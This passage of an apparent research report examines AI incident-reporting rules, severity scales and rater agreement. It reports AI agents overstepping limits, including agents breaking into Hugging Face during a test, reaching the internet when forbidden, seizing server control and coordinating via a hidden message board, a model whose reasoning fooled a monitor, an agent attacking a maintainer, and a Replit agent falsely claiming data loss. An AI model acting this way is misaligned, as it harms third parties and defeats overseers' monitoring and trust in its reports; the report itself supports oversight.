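| California, SB 53 | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except for some deception of developers | Only that deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
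| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

### One moderate incident under four rules

Suppose a recruitment agency in Europe, with some American clients, uses an AI agent to rank applicants and send shortlists to employers. The agent runs on another company's frontier model. Then it attaches the wrong file and sends 40 employers details of 20,000 applicants' disabilities and illnesses. Nobody is physically hurt, but several applicants lose job offers and the agency spends €2 million dealing with the leak. On the MIT scale, the incident would score 3 out of 5 for both privacy and financial loss.

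Under Article 73, the company that sells the recruitment agent would probably have to report the leak, because privacy is a fundamental right and 20,000 people is a large number, although all the Commission's examples of reportable infringements involve discrimination or biased errors. The maker of the underlying model would have a similar duty under the code if it found out about the leak. Signatories agree to look for incidents in places such as news coverage, social media and incident databases, but they might find nothing if the agency kept the leak quiet.

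The two American laws would require a report only if the damage became catastrophic, whether the file contained 20,000 names or 20 million.

| Version of the incident | Article 73, once it applies | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak as described | Probably | Probably | No |
| An employee stops the email just in time | No | No | No |
| Distress puts an applicant in hospital | Yes | Yes | Only if it counts as bodily injury from a loss of control |
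| The agent hides the leak from the agency | As for the original leak | As for the original leak | No |
| The agent hides it from the model's developer | As for the original leak | As for the original leak | Only if it got round the developer's controls and materially raised catastrophic risk |

No regulator would hear about the near miss in the second version. The last two versions involve worse conduct, but under the European rules that matters only if it also makes the harm worse.

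### What the reporting proposals ask for

Several groups have proposed much more detailed reports. The OECD's 29 criteria, which are intended to become a global benchmark, use the OECD's own definition of an incident, so they focus on actual harm. CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting, by Dixon and Frase (2025), also covers near misses. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise the CSET proposal, a report would describe the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context.

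Those headings could cover almost anything about an agent, but they don't prompt anyone to include it. A company could list the model's name and version under "technical data" and leave out that the agent had permission to delete live files.

Pustozerova and colleagues fix this with a much more specific list, based on input from 23 experts from universities and industry, of 17 elements that matter when someone compromises an agent's security. They ask how much autonomy the designers allowed and how much the agent exercised. They also ask which tools the agent could use and which it did use, with the arguments it passed to each and the responses it got. Finally, they ask for the full chain of delegation, which would show whether the dangerous instruction came from a person, another agent or a poisoned document.

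The list has no element for reversibility or human overreliance. Investigators could get some idea of overreliance from the record of messages between the agent and its user, which would show what the agent said before the user approved something, but not whether the user read it. The list also leaves out harm and severity because it describes the agent, so it would work best alongside a form like CSET's.

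A report that contained every message and authentication token could leak secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident to force a competitor to disclose them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it reports. They suggest replacing free text with broad categories, which would protect people's privacy but make a severity rating harder to check.

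Companies also need to have kept the evidence. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. The Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains the logging rules.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined whether reporting rules cover the incidents they are meant to. They started with 27 possible factors from AI regulation and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention.

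| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did anyone take model weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
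| 5. Harm | Is the harm in a recognised category, and is it at Level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? |

An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches Level 4 and spreads across borders. A near miss that reveals a wider problem leads to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. The rest go to "discard".

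Unlike the expert proposal, the framework treats reversibility separately, with distinct questions about containing the damage, regaining control, restoring the technology and repairing the effects on society. It leaves out autonomy and intent. Gomez and colleagues argue that autonomy alone doesn't justify escalation, and that intent is rarely clear in the first hours and doesn't affect whether countries need to coordinate. The World Health Organization likewise wants to know about an outbreak whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

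They then applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
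| Chatbot users in distress across several companies' products | Escalate |
| An agent publicly attacked the matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
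| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Websites linked to Russia planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria were easiest to apply to the espionage case, which had a clear beginning, serious consequences and an obvious role for AI. The Moltbook case shows why near misses need their own criterion. In under three minutes, researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use to log in. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3, but an attacker with the same access could have caused harm rated 4 or 5.

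The school shooting was a "discard" because AI was a possible way to detect the danger but did not cause it. That follows from the first criterion, though many people would still want a regulator to know that a company had seen warning signs and told nobody.

### Why some harms never reached Level 4

The severity scale has no descriptions of distress or lost dignity, as scoring the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users showed. Neither case reached Level 4 in any category, even though regulators clearly treated the harm as severe. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories.

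This makes the two "escalate" results hard to explain, since the fifth criterion requires Level 4. Gomez and colleagues say the incidents met it once the pattern criterion had grouped many small harms. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 of these images an hour, and they estimate that the total reached Level 4 or 5, even though a single image might be a 2 or 3. But they also say the incidents stayed at Level 3 when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. The escalations therefore seem to depend on the researchers' judgement that the total was severe, and someone who applied the published scale strictly could have left the incidents at Level 3.

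It would be better to define Level 4 properly for psychological harm, based on how many people became ill and for how long, than to let several 3s count as a 4. Combining 3s would be easy, but it could count the same harm more than once. For example, a humiliating fake image might get a 3 each for privacy, rights and toxic content, all for one injury to one person.

### Four ways that rules miss incidents

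Gomez and colleagues trace the gaps they found to four features of existing rules. One is that most rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the company that sees the danger can't see the harm. If a model helps someone design a weapon, its developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what happened next. They would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Health authorities already do this for smallpox by requiring a report of even a single case. Gomez and colleagues consider California's deception clause the only current AI rule that works this way, though the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches may too.

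Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. California's thresholds apply to a single incident, so a thousand separate $2 million losses from the same fault would not meet the $1 billion threshold. The EU code lets a company put similar incidents into one report, but each must already be serious. DORA's rule for financial firms, by contrast, can count many small incidents together as a serious one.

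Third, some legal thresholds are almost impossible to test. To know when an incident breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list them, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply, but they leave out a lot. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both the injury and damage thresholds.

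The rules are written for incidents that start and stop. An ongoing problem, such as widespread distress among chatbot users, may have no date from which to count a 15-day deadline.

Lower thresholds alone wouldn't solve these problems, because a threshold works only if the harm is defined and someone collects the data needed to apply the definition. For instance, a rule requiring companies to report emotional dependence would achieve little until they agreed on what it was and started measuring it.

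The stress test is persuasive about how such gaps arise, but it can't show how common they are. It covered only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, designed the criteria and decided on the outcomes themselves. They accept that other assessors might make different judgements, and suggest repeating the exercise with people from several kinds of organisation. They also had no independent list of correct answers, so they call an incident correctly escalated when the outcome matched their own view.

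### Monitoring continuing harm against a baseline

Gomez and colleagues suggest three steps towards monitoring standing conditions the way financial firms monitor fraud. First, companies would agree on categories. OpenAI measures signs of mental health emergencies while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so nobody can combine or compare their results. Second, companies would measure the harm continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Third, companies or a regulator would set a tolerance, and a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a rate above a fixed limit would trigger a report.

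The choice of baseline matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose 100 conversations per million show signs of harm, and a company must report any rise of more than 25%. A jump to 130 would trigger a report. But if the rate rises by 5% a month and the company compares each month only with the one before, it will never have to report, even though the rate doubles in about 15 months. A fixed baseline would avoid this, as would a limit on the rate itself.

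Companies would also have a reason to choose a generous baseline if nobody else set one. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will use their own baselines unless shared definitions and data come first. Collecting enough data will take time and probably cooperation between competitors.

### How low should the threshold be?

The best argument for a high threshold is that regulators have time to read only a limited number of reports. The Commission's draft guidance describes the word "serious" as a filter against reports that require no action. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day, and one in 10,000 ends in a near miss. That one company would produce 36,500 reports a year if it reported every near miss. Ten analysts, each reading 20 reports a week, would need about three and a half years to read them, and an important report might go unread for most of that time. Writing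 detailed reports also takes engineers away from fixing the problem, and the reports create more copies of sensitive data.

However, the same guidance says the first purpose of reporting is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns, and a rule that ignores near misses is poorly suited to that. California's threshold is even less suited to early warning, because in many cases the first report would arrive after dozens of people had been hurt.

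A low threshold also does little good if the law covers the wrong companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York decides which models to cover by the resources used to train them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. An agent with a modest model and access to a company's payments could also do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would instead consider autonomy, tool use and where an agent operates. They would also collect reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly published model usually can't see how people use it.

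The two sides are easier to reconcile than they look, because a near miss doesn't need the same report as a death. Companies could send full reports of serious incidents within days and a table of near misses every quarter, with details of only the worst few. The EU code already calls for aggregate data on near misses, but only alongside a serious incident, so removing that condition would be a small change. The 36,500 near misses would then take up a few lines, but the table would be useful only if companies classified near misses the same way.

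## Do different raters give the same incident the same score?

Near-miss tables, loss statistics and reporting thresholds work only if people who read the same report choose the same severity level. Inter-rater reliability is how much independent raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. Few researchers have measured it for AI incidents, but the results so far suggest that raters agree more about the kind of harm than about its severity.

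### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of incidents to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when nearly every incident is minor.

| | B: minor | B: moderate | B: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor | 88 | 3 | 1 | 92 |
| A: moderate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A: severe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 92 | 5 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 88 + 1 + 1 = 90 incidents, or 90%. But each rater called 92 incidents minor, so they would have agreed on most of them even if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

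κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.92² + 0.05² + 0.03², or about 0.85, so kappa is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. If each rater had put a third of the incidents at each level, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.85.

The low kappa reflects disagreement that would matter in practice. If a team woke an engineer for every incident rated above "minor", each rater would have them wake someone eight times, but only four of those times would be for the same incidents.

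Plain kappa treats a disagreement between "minor" and "severe" the same as one between "minor" and "moderate". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. A gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. For the 100 incidents, weighted kappa is 0.42 with linear weights and 0.49 with quadratic weights.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports on two assessors who rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Researchers often call the first value "moderate" and the second "substantial", so a reader given only the label can't tell which weights were used.

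Giving raters partial credit for choosing neighbouring levels is reasonable for studying trends, but less so for deciding whether to page someone. GitLab's S2 and S3 are neighbouring levels, but an S2 pages the on-call engineer and an S3 can wait until working hours. A company that uses a scale to decide when to page someone should measure whether raters agree on that decision.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters showed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

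α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and can treat severity levels as ordered or unordered. Alpha for the 100 incidents is 0.34 when the levels are treated as unordered. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

A high value of any of these statistics doesn't show that the ratings are correct. Two raters who both believed the Replit agent's false claim that the data was unrecoverable would have given the incident the same incorrect severity level.

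### How consistently people score software flaws

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a related field. The researchers surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked each to score four of eight security flaws under version 3.1. They focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experts had told them often cause arguments.

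| Flaw | Choice | How people split |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaw that a malicious PDF triggers | Attack Vector | About 70% network, 30% local |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw that a malicious PDF triggers | Attack Vector | About 60% local, 40% network |
| Banking app that doesn't verify servers | Attack Vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network |
| Malicious code that runs when a victim clicks a link | User Interaction | 76% required |
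| Malicious code stored on a page that a victim visits | User Interaction | 58% required |
| Five of the eight flaws | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed |

People understandably disagreed about Attack Vector, since a malicious PDF usually arrives over the internet but the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. For stored code, they disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as taking part in the attack. According to the official examples, it does, but many people didn't seem to know that.

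Of the three metrics, raters agreed least on Scope, with agreement close to zero for all five flaws. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Scope is also one of the metrics that Microsoft and NVD scored differently for EchoLeak.

Similar splits between raters can produce very different agreement scores. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which gives more credit when people choose neighbouring values. It was 0.75 for the banking app and 0.33 for Chrome, largely because "network" is next to "adjacent network" on the scale but two steps from "local".

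Choosing a different value doesn't always change the severity label. The official ratings for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ only in Attack Vector, which results in scores of 8.8 and 7.8, both labelled "high". But some people seem to choose values that produce the label they want. One participant admitted choosing "physical" arbitrarily because it produced a low score.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored originally, and 68% of them changed the severity label of at least one. Overall, 51 of the 118 labels changed (43%). About 68% of people would change at least one label if each label had an independent 43% chance of changing, so the two figures reflect the same amount of inconsistency. Of the changed labels, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like noise than a change of mind about how severe such flaws are.

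These figures probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS scores are in general. The team picked choices that experts had found difficult and, for the follow-up, some of the flaws that people had rated least consistently. Two of the eight flaws were the absence of a precaution, which doesn't allow an attack on its own, and some participants doubted that CVSS should score these two at all. People scoring flaws at work also usually know more about the affected product and can ask colleagues.

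Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often people matched the official answers. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. The guidance is spread over three documents, which probably makes it harder to use.

Version 4.0 changes two of the three disputed choices. Its "passive" level of User Interaction explicitly covers a visit to an altered page, which should settle the argument about stored code. However, raters now have to distinguish passive interaction from active. Version 4.0 also drops Scope, but raters must still decide where the boundary between systems lies.

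Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with version 4.0. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined how consistently different organisations assign scores, but it also used version 3.1. Some organisations with many comparable entries, such as Oracle, scored them consistently, so a team may be able to develop consistent scoring habits even if they differ from another team's. The researchers believe their method would work for version 4.0, but they didn't try it.

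### Why the formula can be sound when its inputs aren't

NIST's finding that the version 3.1 formula closely matches expert opinion is consistent with all of this, because a formula can be accurate even when raters disagree about its inputs. Mell and colleagues gave 12 experts descriptions of flaws with every CVSS choice already filled in, and asked which flaws were worse. The experts never had to decide whether a malicious PDF was a network attack. Mell and colleagues were therefore testing how the formula turns choices into a score, while Wunder and colleagues tested how raters make those choices in the first place.

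Even with the choices filled in, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of the pairs of flaws on average, and for 14.4% they put the two flaws in opposite orders. One expert repeated the exercise and changed their answers for 27.9% of the pairs. The method for merging the experts' answers turned each pair of opposing votes into a single vote for a tie, so the combined ranking hides some of the disagreement.

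Another expert had ranked everything backwards. The team noticed only because that expert's answers conflicted with the others' for 82% of the pairs, and it then reversed that expert's answers. Raters could easily make the same mistake with agent incidents, since the worst level is 1 on most SEV scales but 5 on the MIT scale.

Different scoring systems can also disagree even when every rater uses them correctly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared how CVSS, SSVC and two systems that predict attacks rated 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, and found that the systems disagreed about which vulnerabilities mattered most. This is partly because the systems are designed to measure different things, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable raters are.

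### What researchers have measured for AI incidents

In the most direct test of severity ratings, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to read the reports on ten incidents and rate ten kinds of harm for each. Their agreement was low, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.31. This seems to be the only published agreement figure for the severity of AI incidents. The reviewers agreed more on the legal risk category under the EU's AI Act, where kappa was 0.56.

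The initiative attributes the disagreement to differences in experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement. The scale probably contributed too. Few incidents cause all ten kinds of harm, so the reviewers may have agreed on many "negligible" ratings and disagreed about the few ratings that mattered, as raters A and B did. The 100 pairs of ratings also come from only ten incidents, so one misleading report could affect several pairs.

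*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, though not of severity. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents from a collection of 1,331 public incidents involving children. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. Some of the worst disagreements were over whether a use was improper or malicious, a distinction that is also a problem for anyone grading conduct.

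Their coders also flagged cases where serious harm was plausible but the reports couldn't confirm it. Cohen's kappa for this flag was only 0.58, though kappa isn't strictly comparable with alpha. The result makes sense, because two people can read the same news story and imagine very different worst cases. Ratings of potential harm are therefore likely to be less reliable than ratings of realised harm, which is another reason to record them separately.

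*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a scheme for AI security incidents that three of its authors tried on five cases. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. The index does not correct for chance agreement. The coders disagreed most on the fields about harm, an area in which two of them had much less background than the third.

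*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives no agreement figure for the database's CSET labels, but it reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators without eliminating it. Kumar and colleagues rightly decided not to calculate agreement for the Agent Incident Registry, because the second reviewer could see the first labels. A reviewer who sees "harm realised" already filled in is likely to look for reasons to accept it.

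### The one test of AIVSS

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) tested AIVSS on threats to Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. Eight people from universities and industry each scored 15 of 25 threats. They made the 11 choices in CVSS 4.0 and rated the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the final severity labels.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
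| Same label for a pair of raters | 92.3% | 84.6–98.0% |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963–1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520–0.978 |

AC2 is an alternative to kappa that drops less when most ratings fall at one level. This makes it more stable, but it can also be high despite substantial disagreement. For the 100 invented incidents, quadratic-weighted AC2 would be about 0.95, even though the raters agreed on only four of the incidents that would wake an engineer. Aviv and colleagues sensibly report alpha too, and its wide interval better shows how much can be concluded from 25 threats.

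The result is still the best evidence that people can apply AIVSS consistently. The raters worked independently, and the threats deliberately included some near the border between "medium" and "high". But the published figures cover the final labels, and raters can score the factors differently and still reach the same label. The study used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the sum of the factors, then multiplies by 0.97. A half-point disagreement on one factor therefore moves the score by about 0.24, while "medium" covers nearly three points.

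Version 0.8 has a different formula, so the test would need repeating. The raters also scored possible attacks on one well-described protocol, which is easier than working out what happened from a news report. No published study appears to have had independent people score the same real agent incidents with AIVSS, SEV levels or NIST's incident categories.

### Language models as raters

Databases increasingly use language models because people can't read every report. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an OpenAI model assigns the monitor's severity labels. The monitor classifies each event as an incident or a hazard by taking the most common classification among its news articles. An agency story printed in three newspapers would therefore count three times, although the extra copies add no new information.

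A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that rated every incident 2 out of 5 would be perfectly consistent, but its kappa with human raters would be zero. A common, milder version of this fault is score-range bias, in which a model uses only a narrow part of the scale.

The MIT pilot compared eight models' ratings with the consensus its two reviewers reached after discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly exceeded the human figure for severity, yet it was the least consistent when rating the same incident three times. Its consistency averaged 69% across all five classification tasks, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating a request is therefore a useful check, but it can't replace comparing a model's ratings with people's.

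On the tracker's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. For severity, the experts' agreement is a kappa of only 0.31, so matching it is a low standard. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the consensus should contain fewer mistakes than either expert's first attempt.

Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the AI Act's risk categories less often than expected by chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched the human raters' level of agreement. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so it plans to keep a separate set for future checks.

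Adding more models doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used two models from different developers to label posts and calls their agreement "a consistency check, not a validity check". Both models were trained on text that includes a lot of discussion of AI safety, so they could share false expectations. Similarly, five models that read an early story about the Replit deletion might all wrongly record permanent data loss.

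A model's ratings can also reflect the views of whoever writes its instructions. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people think about policy risks, two people and a model sorted 200 written answers into two groups. One of the people, Rater A, had helped write the definitions and then adapted them for the model.

| Pair | Kappa, all 200 answers | Kappa, 100 random answers |
|---|---|---|
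| Rater A and rater B | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Model and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The model agreed more with rater A in both columns, though the differences are small and could be due to chance. The model also seemed to agree with rater A more than another person did, but not on the randomly chosen answers, which better represent ordinary use. The estimates for those random answers are also very uncertain, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.93 for the model and rater A.

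Models may have improved since some of these tests. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* reports that when ChatGPT was tried in 2024, its overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55, and it advises using models only to support people. A newer model could do much better, but someone has to test it with the instructions it will actually use.

### What a validation needs

A convincing test would give all raters the same evidence and keep them from seeing each other's labels. The raters should include people with different jobs, since an engineer and a lawyer might disagree more than two AI researchers do. Some should rate the same incidents again months later, as in the CVSS study. If a model does some of the rating, the testers should compare its scores separately with those of each person, including people who had no part in writing its instructions.

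The sample needs enough severe incidents to test whether raters agree on them. If 3% of incidents are severe, a random sample of 100 would contain about three, and one disputed case could change the result a lot. Finding 30 would take a random sample of about 1,000. Deliberately adding severe cases takes less work, but the testers should then report results for the random and added cases separately, because changing the mix of cases also changes kappa.

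They also need a statistic that suits the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) checked whether the statistics in 55 papers suited the number of raters, the type of scale, and whether the same people rated every item. To pass, a paper also had to state and explain a threshold for acceptable agreement. Aviv and colleagues state a threshold of 0.61, but they acknowledge that they borrowed it from guidelines for kappa and that nobody has validated it for AC2.

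Publishing the full table of ratings would avoid much of the argument about which agreement statistic to use, because readers could calculate kappa, alpha or AC2 themselves. They could also see whether raters disagreed about trivial incidents or about whether an incident was serious enough to wake an engineer.

### How to make ratings more consistent

Raters agree more easily about things they can check. In the study of security controls, the two assessors disagreed most when documents described a precaution but there was no evidence that it was running. The paper concludes that clearer rules about evidence would help. For an agent incident, "the company restored the data from a backup within a day" describes a severity level better than "moderate data loss", particularly with a real case as an example.

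The NCC MERP index, which many hospitals use to classify medication errors, is a good model for scoring incidents consistently. It classifies errors by whether they reached the patient, whether any harm was temporary or permanent, and whether the patient needed treatment or a longer hospital stay. Staff can determine most of this from medical records without first deciding how "serious" the error was. A similar scale for agents could record whether a deletion reached live data and whether anyone restored it. Raters might still disagree, though, because public reports on agents are much less detailed than medical records.

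Practice also seems to help. The raters in the AIVSS test worked through two examples first, and those in *The As-If Machine* had three rounds of calibration. But neither study compared trained raters with untrained ones, and the people who consulted the CVSS documentation may simply have been more careful. A company could easily test this by giving practice examples to half of its raters, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups.

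Raters using a decision tree all answer the same questions in the same order, so a team can see exactly where two raters disagreed. But a single disagreement can change the outcome, as with CISA's changed answer on EchoLeak, so teams should test the questions near the top of the tree most carefully.

Scoring separate fields has a similar benefit, but combining them can reduce agreement. If raters agree on each of four fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four only 66% of the time. The two models in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* agreed on some fields but not others, and multiplying the fields amplified the disagreement. A company should report agreement for each field as well as for the final level.

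Raters also need to be able to answer "unknown". Jiao and colleagues left the harm to the individual child blank in 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the reports didn't support a category. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, let analysts decline to estimate harm when the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude. Their count of conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, based on 12 database records. Forcing raters to pick one number from that range would create disagreements that the evidence can't settle.

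But marking incidents "unknown" can also make a scale look more reliable than it is. If raters A and B had marked their ten disputed incidents as unknown, they would have agreed on 100% of the rest. Those ten include six of the eight incidents that each rater had placed above "minor", so any agreement figure should come with the number of unknowns.

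## Why might organisations under-report incidents or rate them too low?

Raters can score only the incidents they hear about, and they usually hear about them from the organisation that ran the agent. A serious incident can drop out of the statistics in three ways:

- Nobody notices it.
- Somebody notices it, but the organisation doesn't disclose it.
- The organisation discloses it but rates it too low.

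Serious incidents can go unnoticed, undisclosed or underrated, and these losses compound. If organisations noticed half of their serious incidents, disclosed half of those and rated 60% of the disclosed ones correctly, only 15% would appear in public as serious. A law that made them disclose everything they noticed would raise that to only 30%.

### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

Suppose a company knows about an incident and cares only about money. Disclosing it costs *C* in legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers. Saying nothing is free unless someone finds out. If the chance of that is *q*, and discovery would cost *P* including any fine, the company reports when

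*qP* > *C*

If *C* is €400,000 and *P* is €3 million (both invented figures), the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above about 13%.

A reporting threshold gives the company another option. Suppose the law requires a report for any incident rated 4 or 5 out of 5, and an honest rater would give this one a 4. The figures below are also invented.

| Choice | Chance of paying | Cost | Expected cost |
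|---|---|---|---|
| Report it as a 4 | 100% | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Conceal it | 20% | €3 million | €600,000 |
| Record it as a 3, so no report is due | 10% | €1 million | €100,000 |

This company would rather report the incident accurately than conceal it, but it would do best by reporting it as a 3. The penalty for under-rating is smaller than for concealment because the company can claim that it made an honest judgement. That claim is plausible when trained reviewers agree as little as the two in MIT's pilot did.

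The organisation would choose differently only if outsiders caught more than 40% of low ratings, or if the law defined level 4 by facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether anyone restored the data. A bigger fine for concealment wouldn't change its choice.

A regulator could look for signs that firms are rating incidents too low. DORA's cost threshold is €100,000, so many incidents estimated at €95,000 and hardly any at €105,000 would suggest that firms were lowering their estimates to stay under it. The regulator would need data on incidents below the threshold, which most reporting rules don't collect.

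The model assumes that the company already knows about the incident. Looking for incidents costs money, and finding one may create a duty to report it, so a company may prefer not to look. A law that punishes only those who knowingly fail to report gives companies more reason not to look.

### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a series of disclosures.

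| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems during a test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three intrusions by its own models |
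| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. Discovery was therefore already likely, so OpenAI's quick disclosure reveals little about what it would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to report. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected anything.

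Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. That set led it to a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, picking up all four known cases and no others of similar or worse severity. But when it tested some of its new monitors on the incidents, it found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real.

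Critics have argued that the public learned about these incidents by luck. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* says outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because of the attack on Hugging Face. That is hard to prove, but the timing is consistent with it. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement, and Meta disclosed an intrusion of its own in the weeks that followed, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

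### Low ratings without concealment

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several warning signs that its staff saw well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

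On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

An organisation can under-report an incident or rate it too low without meaning to hide anything. The responders in June were looking at a test of hacking skills, so hacking probably seemed unremarkable. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is now writing rules that tie particular kinds of agent behaviour to a severity level and a required response. It also says a monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

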